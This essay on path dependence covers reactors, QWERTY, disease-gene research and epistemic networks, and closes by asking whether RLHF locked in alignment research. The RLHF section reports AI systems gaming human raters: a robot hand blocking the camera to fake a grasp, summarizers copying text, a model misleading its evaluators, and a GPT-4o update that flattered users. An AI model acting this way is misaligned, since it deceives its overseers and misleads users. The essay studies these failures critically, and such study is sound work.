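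These figures show that the government supported nuclear power generously, but they don't show how much more support light-water reactors received than their rivals. The liability limit, for instance, would also have protected the owner of a heavy-water plant.

To get the industry started, the manufacturers also sold 14 early plants, ready to run, at a fixed price. They lost money on these plants but gained experience and customers. Liebowitz and Margolis expect this kind of investment from the owner of a better technology. Here it came from companies that already had the lead, and they would have had much the same reason to invest if light water had been the worse option.

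Other countries followed, including France, which gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water around 1970. Light water clearly dominates, though the Breakthrough Institute's *A Tale of Two Technologies* exaggerates slightly when it reports that nearly every nuclear plant built in more than half a century has been a light-water reactor. Canada and India have built many heavy-water reactors.

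It is much less clear that one of the alternatives was better. Cowan writes that people consider light water inferior, and he reports that heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first. This is useful evidence, but running costs are only part of a plant's cost, and heavy water is expensive to produce. The British government persisted with gas-cooled reactors, and its second generation of them ran years late and far over budget.

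Britain's difficulties might mean that gas cooling was a worse idea, but we would also expect them if it was a good idea that too few engineers had experience with. General relativity similarly made little progress while most physicists worked on other things. Nobody developed both types of reactor with similar effort, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The case is therefore good evidence that an early lead can decide which technology people use, but fairly weak evidence that they ended up with the wrong one.

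The lead was not really an accident, either. In Arthur's model, thousands of people arrive at random, but in the reactor case one large organisation, the Navy, had an urgent need. It chose well for submarines, and the power industry then adopted a design that had been chosen for a different purpose.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the standard typewriter keyboard, called QWERTY after its first six letters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) popularized the example among economists.

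Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years from 1867 trying to make his typewriter work properly. Its typebars tended to jam if the typist hit keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters to reduce this. The arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout, which put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

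The machine sold badly at first. David estimates that the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Engineers were finding ways to build typewriters without the jamming problem, and some successful machines used a layout called the "Ideal" keyboard. The ten letters in its middle row can make over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

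David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter was more useful to an employer if many typists knew its layout, and a layout was more useful to a typist if many employers had machines that used it. QWERTY therefore became cheaper and more convenient for everyone as it spread. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap. A manufacturer with an unusual keyboard could switch to QWERTY and immediately sell to employers of trained typists, so manufacturers adapted to typists.

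This explains why the industry settled on a single layout. David also claimed that it settled on "the wrong system". In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout that was meant to be faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that the extra speed would pay for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reported finding almost no evidence for this superiority. They retold the story in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine *Reason*. They could not find the Navy report at several major libraries, and finally found a copy held by Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

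In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 had further training on QWERTY and gained only 28 percent. But the Navy measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Navy also didn't explain in its report how it chose the typists. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's expert on this kind of study at the time and, by one later account, ran the experiment himself.

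A better experiment in the mid-1950s gave a different result. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for the General Services Administration, which buys the US government's office equipment. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then had ten QWERTY typists of similar skill train alongside them, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. He concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. With only ten people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for Dvorak, but its result is hard to reconcile with the Navy's figure of ten days.

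Later studies suggest that any advantage is small. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak in 1973, after 104 hours of training. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had reached only 97.6 percent of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three ergonomic studies that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. They describe this as no clear advantage, which seems slightly too strong, since all three favour Dvorak. But these gains are far below the 20 to 40 percent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted.

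Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that QWERTY won for lack of competition. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and typists on other keyboards sometimes won them or claimed records. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. These results show that QWERTY had serious rivals, though they reflect the champions' skill more than the quality of their keyboards.

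Jane Takes On History's blog post *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether markets stay with an inferior product. They found no case of this and concluded that the danger is mainly theoretical. This counts against the idea that markets get stuck easily, but people in a laboratory do not have years of typing practice to lose, and that was central to David's explanation. Historians still disagree about the keyboard itself. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) blame David's article for fixing two important misconceptions in many people's minds.

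### A test for harmful lock-in

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "path dependence" for situations that differ a lot in how bad they are. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, including one from 1443 in Florence cathedral. Clockmakers later settled on clockwise, and nobody is worse off for it.

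In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. For that reason, Liebowitz and Margolis do not count it as inefficient. They also classify as second-degree some cases in which people discover the better option later, but switching would cost too much.

In third-degree path dependence, the mistake is avoidable. A better option exists, somebody knows about it or could find out, and there is a feasible way to adopt it that would be worth the cost, but people stay with the worse option anyway. Only this degree amounts to harmful lock-in. It gives a test with three questions:

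1. Was there a better option?
2. Could it have been known at the time?
3. Would switching have cost less than it gained?

Lock-in is harmful if the answer to all three questions is yes at the same time. This condition is hard to meet because the answers tend to change in opposite directions. Switching is easy at first, when nobody knows which option is better. People may find out later, but by then they have trained typists and built power stations, which makes switching harder.

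The Dvorak keyboard is at most slightly better than QWERTY. Suppose that Dvorak is 5 percent faster and that a QWERTY typist needs 100 hours of practice to get back to her old speed. Even if she gained the full 5 percent immediately afterwards, she would have to type for about 2,000 hours to make up the lost time. That is a year of full-time typing, or more than five years at an hour a day. Switching could be worthwhile for a young professional, but it isn't for most people. Somebody who has never learned to type has a better case for Dvorak, especially now that most computers can switch layouts for free. Few beginners choose it, which suggests that the benefit is small, although they may also want to be able to use other people's keyboards.

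It is uncertain whether a better type of reactor existed. If one did, it would have been hard to identify in the mid-1950s, when nobody had run any type of power reactor for long. Engineers did know that a power station has different needs from a submarine, which was a reason to test other types before ordering dozens of plants. So this was most plausibly second-degree path dependence, though a more patient programme might have avoided it.

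Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how many people switch. In the example where B improves twice as fast as A but a hundred people have already chosen A, a B-lover who arrives next and chooses B alone would get 10 instead of 108. But if everyone who arrived from then on chose B, they would get more in total than if they all chose A, as long as there were more than about 200 of them. The later ones would gain enough to compensate the early ones, if somebody could arrange it. A field can therefore be stuck even though each person in it has good reasons not to switch.

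Liebowitz and Margolis would count the cost of coordinating a switch as part of the cost of switching. That is reasonable, but it makes harmful lock-in very hard to find, because whenever people fail to coordinate, one can say that coordination must have been too expensive. The test is useful only if one estimates that cost separately instead of inferring it from the fact that nobody switched.

Whether people could have known about a better option depends partly on what they tried. Cowan later modelled this in work from 1991, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss. In his model, each trial of a technology improves it and makes people more certain how good it is. People who keep choosing technology A therefore improve A and learn more about its value, but learn nothing about its rival, B. It is fair to say that they could have known B was better if a month's work would have shown it, but if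 that would have taken ten years and a new industry, they probably could not have known.

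## Disease genes: how a decent early result can stop the search for a better one

Typewriter makers stayed with QWERTY largely because so many typists had already learned it. But researchers can settle on a worse option even when they could switch freely. This can happen if they already know of one fairly good option and can all use whatever the others discover.

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, using a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of data on the genes behind human diseases. Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and each is a potential drug target. Approved drugs target fewer than 10 percent of them, although some of the neglected genes may well be better targets.

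### A model of shared search

In the model, a group of people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each kind is, but not which project is which. In each of two periods, everyone picks a project and receives its value. They choose in turn and can see what the others have picked, but they learn the values only at the end of the period. In the second period they can pick any project, including a good one somebody else found. If several people pick the same project, each gets its full value.

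Suppose there are five people and five projects. Each project has a 0.7 chance of being worth 0, a 0.2 chance of being worth 3 and a 0.1 chance of being worth 10. An untried project is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6 on average.

If nobody knows anything about the individual projects, the five people will each try a different one. They lose nothing by doing this, because all the projects look the same, and they learn more for the second period. The chance that at least one project is worth 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The best of the five is worth 5.36 on average, so each person expects 1.6 + 5.36 = 6.96 over the two periods.

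Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 3. Anyone who picks it twice gets 6. Someone who explores alone expects only 1.6 in the first period. In the second, she picks the new project if it turned out to be worth 10 and otherwise goes back to the known one, so she expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Her total of 5.3 is less than 6, so she doesn't explore. She would have even less reason to explore if other people were doing it, because she could use what they found. So nobody explores, and the group never finds a project worth 10.

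| What everyone knows at the start | Expected total per person | Chance that the group finds a high-value project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.96 | 41% |
| One project is worth 0 | 6.29 | 34% |
| One project is worth 3 | 6 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20 | 100% |

The group does worse knowing about a decent project than knowing about a worthless one, even though the information is accurate and everyone acts rationally. This happens because an explorer bears the whole loss from exploring but gets only part of the benefit. On average she gives up 1.4 in the first period and gains 0.7 in the second. The other four people also gain 0.7 each from her result, so the group gains 3.5 in exchange for the 1.4 she gives up. A payment of slightly more than 0.7 would persuade her to explore. The payment needed stays the same however many people have used the known project, whereas in Arthur's model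 of competing technologies, the subsidy needed to change course grows with every adopter.

The effect also requires a high-value project to be worth between about 8.1 and 13.5. Above that range, people would explore for their own benefit. Below it, the group would be better off knowing about the medium project than knowing nothing. A longer time horizon also favors exploring. With four periods instead of two, a lone explorer would expect 12.7, compared with 12 for staying put. So the model applies best to people who need a good result soon, such as researchers on short contracts.

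Hoelzemann and colleagues also consider competition by limiting how many people can profit from the same project. If only the first three people to choose a project get anything from it, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the group has a 19 percent chance of finding a project worth 10. If only the first person gets anything, the other four try all the unknown projects, and the chance rises to 34 percent.

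### Searching for diamonds in Vienna

To test whether people behave like this, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60 percent chance of containing a topaz, a 20 percent chance of a ruby and a 20 percent chance of a diamond. In one version, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. The rules were the same as in the model, and in some rounds participants could see from the start what one mountain contained.

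In the main version, without competition, groups that started with no information explored 83 percent of the mountains and found a diamond whenever there was one. Groups that could see a ruby explored only 45 percent of the hidden mountains and found a diamond in 46 percent of the rounds that had one. After adjusting for differences between sessions, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

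The groups that saw a ruby earned only about 5 percent less, because a ruby is still fairly valuable. They earned about 4.8 euros more per group in the first period but about 8 euros less in the second, so a group that is losing out in this way may look successful for a while.

People also explored more than the model predicts. With the values in the experiment, participants who cared only about their average earnings would never have left the ruby. Participants who minded risk less were more likely to leave it. Real groups may therefore get stuck less completely than the model's groups, although the effect on discoveries was still large.

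Competition reduced the harm from seeing a ruby, as predicted. When only three people could profit from a mountain, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, but it still lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points. When only one person could profit, seeing a ruby had no effect on exploration or discoveries. These results come from far fewer rounds than the main ones, and the 24-point estimate is only weakly significant.

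### The search for disease genes

Tangier disease is a rare condition in which people have very little HDL, the "good" cholesterol, in their blood. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link between the disease and a gene called APOA1, and much of the later research followed that lead. The cause is a different gene, ABCA1, which scientists didn't identify until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, a hereditary disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

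Two diseases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DisGeNET, a database that scores the strength of the evidence linking each gene to a disease. They called the bottom 60 percent of scores low, the next 30 percent medium and the top 10 percent high, and counted the discovery of a high-scoring gene as a breakthrough. For each disease, they took the highest-scoring gene found before 2000, then checked whether scientists had made a breakthrough by 2019.

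They report that, among 3,864 diseases studied between 1980 and 2019, a medium early result made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely than a low one did, and delayed it by an average of 2.8 years. These headline figures match the paper's results for diseases with more than 25 publications. The effects are smaller in the main analysis, which also includes less-studied diseases: 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years.

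The diseases might also differ in other ways. Some may have many genes of moderate importance and no outstanding one, in which case scientists would find medium genes early and never make a breakthrough, however widely they searched. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if laboratory mice have a version of it. Scientists first publish on such genes about 2.6 years earlier than on others. If the genes with mouse versions happen to be medium ones for a particular disease, scientists are likely to get a medium result early, mainly because those genes are cheaper to study and not because of the disease itself. For Tangier disease, 7 of the 27 candidate genes with mouse versions were medium, compared with only 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

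This method gives much larger effects, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely and almost 16 years later. But these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the comparison group now includes diseases for which scientists had already found a high-scoring gene before 2000, and these count as breakthroughs automatically. The method also requires that the share of medium genes among the convenient ones affect breakthroughs only through the early results. That is doubtful, because a disease with more medium genes may have fewer high-scoring ones to find.

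A more direct check on this problem uses only diseases for which scientists had found a high-scoring gene by 2019, so one certainly existed. Among these, a medium early result delayed the discovery by only about 0.7 years, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The evidence that scientists narrow their search is stronger. After they found the first medium gene for a disease, the number of new genes they investigated per paper fell by 24 percent of its average, and it had not been falling before then. This quite plausibly delays some discoveries, but it is uncertain by how much.

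The genetic data also provide only weak evidence that competition reduces the effect. Among the diseases with the fewest research leaders, a medium early result made breakthroughs 16.5 percentage points less likely. Among those with the most, the estimated reduction was 4.4 points and not significant. But the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the first, and the estimated delays were nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. The evidence that competition helps therefore comes mainly from the model and the laboratory results.

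### Why some genes get studied

Hoelzemann and colleagues explain why scientists stay with a decent gene once they have found it, but not which genes they look at first. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers each human gene had received from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features alone. Their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen of the features did nearly as well. They included the gene's length and how much of its protein is present in cells, which affect how easily scientists can study it with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on versions of the gene in other species raised the correlation to 0.87.

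A gene might be both easy to study and important. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times more likely to show signs of medical or biological importance, but these genes received about 13 times as much attention as the least studied ones. The features of genes also predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health better than known links to disease did.

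Scientists tend to keep studying the genes they studied first. The 16 percent of genes they had written about by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015, while 27 percent of genes had never been the main subject of a paper. Scientists already had some data that could help them design experiments on most of these neglected genes, so the original difficulty of studying them was probably no longer the main obstacle.

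Together the two studies suggest how tractability can have a lasting effect. Scientists start with the genes that are easiest to study, so their first decent results are usually about those genes. Those results give other scientists a reason to work on the same genes, even after other genes have become easier to study.

Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, collecting data on all the options at once, as the Human Genome Project did. But Stoeger and colleagues found that, with rare exceptions, that project was not enough to get scientists to explore new genes. A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, helps explain why. Neglected genes often turn up as hits in genome-wide experiments, but scientists return to familiar genes when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes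 the same tendency early in the pandemic, though it was too soon to tell how much the ignored genes mattered.

Scientists may have good personal reasons to stay with well-studied genes. Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on a little-studied gene could put a junior scientist's career at greater risk. Even grants meant for exploratory research mostly led to work on well-studied genes, with 5 percent of genes accounting for half of the publications.

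### When bad luck ends the search

In the streetlight model, people stop searching because of accurate information. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 and 2010 that misleading results can have a similar effect, even among people who share everything they learn.

Suppose an old drug works for 50 percent of patients and a new one works for 50.1 percent. Doctors know the old drug's success rate, but they think the new drug's could be 50.1 or 49.9 percent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better. She then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

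A doctor who is 55 percent confident in the new drug, and then sees it work for only 470 of 1,000 patients, should lower her confidence to 49 percent and go back to the old drug. This does little harm if her colleagues continue with the new drug, because their results may change her mind again. But if all the doctors see the same unlucky results, they may all give up the new drug, so nobody produces any more evidence about it and the group never discovers its mistake.

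Zollman found that groups in which each doctor hears from only two others are more likely to settle on the better drug, though they take longer. The doctors in these groups try different options for long enough to compare them properly before they agree, which he calls transient diversity. Strong initial opinions can have the same effect, but doctors who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree.

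Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In an influential 1954 study, Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients but used a stain that does not show the bacterium well. According to Zollman, Palmer's result persuaded so many doctors that research on the bacterial theory almost stopped for decades.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. If this is right, too much communication of Palmer's misleading result was not the main reason they did so. The streetlight model might fit better, because doctors had used antacids to relieve ulcer symptoms since 1915 and so already had a decent approach to build on. But a good fit is not much evidence that this is what happened.

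The advantage of limited communication is also quite fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each. With ten doctors, the advantage fell to less than 2 percentage points when the new drug worked for 51 percent of patients, and had disappeared when it worked for 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank as the number of doctors or patients grew. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, a fully connected group chose correctly 99 percent of the time and took about 20 rounds, while a group in which each doctor heard from only two others was always right but took nearly 2,000 rounds.

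Limited communication therefore helps only when the better option is hard to identify. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues argue, there are better solutions than ignoring good data. Some people can keep testing an option that looks worse, or the whole group can demand more evidence before it gives up on any option. Transient diversity was useful in all the models they discuss. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps people divided can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

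A group in the streetlight model doesn't have to ignore good data either. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that organisations might sometimes delay releasing intermediate results. In the example with five projects, hiding the medium project would raise the group's expected total from 30 to 36.4, because the five people would then try all five projects. But the group could expect the same total from its projects without secrecy if somebody paid four people to try the unknown ones.

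### Which parts apply to other fields

The incentive problem could arise in any field where people share their results and get nearly full credit for following somebody else's lead, as is common in science. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists who publish a finding second still receive about 79 percent as many citations as those who published it first. Such a field may need somebody to fund exploration even if all its members are sensible and well informed. This explanation differs from the charge that alignment researchers avoid hard problems, because it does not require anyone to misjudge which problems matter.

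The numbers from genetics do not apply to alignment research. The list of genes is fixed, and each gene's role in a disease stays the same however many people study it. A research method can improve as people work on it, as reactors did, so staying with a medium method may eventually produce a good one. The model also assumes that a single attempt reveals a project's exact value, but years of work on a new method may not show how good it could become.

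Work on one option may help with others. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this for genes and found little benefit. A gene with a medium score for one disease was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a high score for a related disease than a gene with no known link to any related disease. Alignment methods may well differ, because researchers can often reuse the software and measurements they developed for one method when they try another.

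Competition may not help much elsewhere either. In the model, it encourages exploration because latecomers to a popular project get nothing. If ten companies can all sell products that use the same method, they may compete fiercely and still have no reason to look for a different one. Exploration depends on how much people gain from joining a crowd, which can be a lot even in a highly competitive field. Hoelzemann and colleagues also note that racing to publish first can lower the quality of research.

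## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a first step that became the standard

Some critics think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has kept alignment researchers from examining better techniques, much as a decent early result in genetics can keep scientists from examining better genes. RLHF's developers saw it as a basic method that would help researchers move on to harder problems, and it then became a standard part of making a chatbot. Whether they were right to start there depends partly on what researchers did next.

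### Turning comparisons into scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version of the method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, collected example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The resulting model usually attempted the task it was given, but the researchers needed a way to score its answers to improve it further.

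People are not very consistent when they grade answers on a scale, but find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the model wrote four to nine answers to each of many prompts, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, which makes good use of the time the contractor spent reading the prompt.

The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and give the answer a score *r*. It assumed that scores and choices are related by the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

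P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If both answers have the same score, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of three points makes it 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)).

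Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and *y*_l is the one the contractor rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise, on average, is

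*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)).

π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it would have done so before this step. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The number β sets how heavily the model pays for moving.

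This penalty is important because the reward model makes mistakes. If training worked perfectly, it would multiply the original probability of each answer by an amount proportional to e^(*r*/β). Suppose the reward model gives a bad answer one point too many. Relative to the others, that answer becomes about 7 times as likely as it should be if β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely if β = 0.1.

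Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary next-word prediction into this step. Without it, the model got worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and adding it removed most of those losses.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings for years, but mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach work with large neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do backflips, which are hard to define with a scoring formula.

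The method's low cost probably persuaded researchers as much as the backflips did. Paul Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game required about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. Christiano later recalled that, before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on human evaluations was impractically expensive.

The experiments also showed that having people compare clips only at the start of training could fail. A system trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the system's behaviour changed.

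Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). GPT-2 could already write, so the feedback only had to steer it. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its style, and people preferred the results to the original model's text 86 percent of the time. The team also released a version of its code for a smaller model.

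Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking for copied text as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the models had learned to copy because copied text passed that check.

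A follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained and monitored the raters much more closely. The raters preferred the new model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but the largest model trained with feedback still won about 65 percent of the time after a correction for length.

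Stiennon and colleagues' experiment was far more expensive than the earlier $60 one. It used thousands of hours of raters' time, and the reinforcement learning for their larger model took the equivalent of 320 days on one graphics processor. They could not afford to put the same effort into collecting excellent example summaries, so their result shows that RLHF worked well, but not that it was a better use of the money than collecting good examples.

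InstructGPT's results gave companies a commercial reason to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

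Ouyang and colleagues argued that RLHF's low safety tax made it more likely to be adopted, because developers might not use an alignment technique with a high one. But they had mostly trained the model to be a useful product, putting helpfulness first even when a request was harmful. When told to be toxic, the model was more toxic than GPT-3.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) reports that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT but slightly different data, with trainers writing both sides of example conversations. It started from a model that had finished pretraining early that year. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Competitors could now see roughly what to build, and could build it from pretrained models they already had.

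### AI feedback and the pipeline of 2026

Human judgement is the slow and expensive part of RLHF. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces much of that judgement with a language model's.

The developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while the AI supplied those for harmlessness.

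A company that already used RLHF could adopt this method easily because it kept the loss, the reward model and most of the software. It also meant that fewer people had to read disturbing text, and that developers could change the rules by editing a sentence instead of hiring people to make thousands of new comparisons. But a method that keeps so much of the old pipeline is likely to keep many of its weaknesses, as Dung and Mai's analysis of failure modes suggests.

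How much of current practice still counts as RLHF depends on the definition. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses the term for methods that collect human evaluations, fit a reward model to them, and train the AI system to score well on that reward model. This definition excludes learning mathematics from a program that checks answers, and it excludes DPO, which trains directly on human comparisons of outputs without a separate reward model.

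Leading developers now combine several of these methods. DeepSeek, for example, finished training its R1 model with automatic checks for mathematics and code, and with reward models for general questions, where no program can tell which answer is better. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, still call RLHF the dominant technical approach to making AI reflect human values. This seems right for how companies train models to be helpful and polite. It is less clear how much human comparisons contribute to a finished model, since companies rarely publish their full training methods. The part of RLHF that has lasted best is its general procedure of pretraining a model, finding some way to score its answers, and reinforcing the good ones.

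### Where human ratings fail

A reward model only approximates what people want. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models to score higher and higher on one, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that scored best.

The raters' habits also shape the result. OpenAI acknowledged on ChatGPT's launch page that the model was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The InstructGPT contractors also agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons.

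Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method or extra safeguards. They count careless mistakes as tractable, because developers can pay raters better or give them more time. They also count as tractable a case in which raters had too little information. In that experiment, people watched a flat image of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, because this looked like grasping to the raters. A second camera would presumably have helped.

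More time or information does not always help, though. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with unlimited time to check a language model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. They class this problem as fundamental, along with the related problem that a model can mislead its raters. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so if people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training makes confident wrong answers more common.

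The most familiar example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Casper and colleagues thought it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to sycophancy, since pretrained models flatter people too. Clearer evidence that rewarding user approval can make it worse came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users had seemed to like the new version in small trials before the release.

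Kazeev and Phan argue that the problem gets worse as models move beyond their raters' expertise. Someone who cannot judge a legal argument or a medical explanation will judge it by how fluent, confident and long it is, so RLHF rewards the appearance of competence. Their position paper relies on earlier experiments, and its contribution is mainly the argument. The argument is plausible, and the summary study supports it, since those raters missed errors in a task that required no special expertise.

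Kazeev and Phan propose grading outcomes instead of approval, for example by whether a patient recovers or a business survives. This would remove one incentive to mislead people but add another, because a model could improve outcomes by exaggerating how well a drug works so that more patients take it. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint that no good outcome can justify breaking. They do not show how to train a model to follow it reliably, and outcomes such as recovery take far longer to measure than a person's choice between two answers.

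### Christiano's defence and the charge against it

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, knew about many of these limits from the beginning, but he still defended the work in early 2023. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. But he did not think anyone knew whether that trouble would come before or after AI had transformed society.

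He also thought it would be hard to make progress on the deeper problems before anyone had implemented the basic solution. Most researchers are not persuaded by a proposal to fix a speculative flaw in a method that does not exist yet. He believed some earlier alignment work had addressed difficulties that would matter only if learning from people took an impractical number of comparisons. Building RLHF would show which difficulties remained. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, would also need the same machinery for learning from expensive human judgements.

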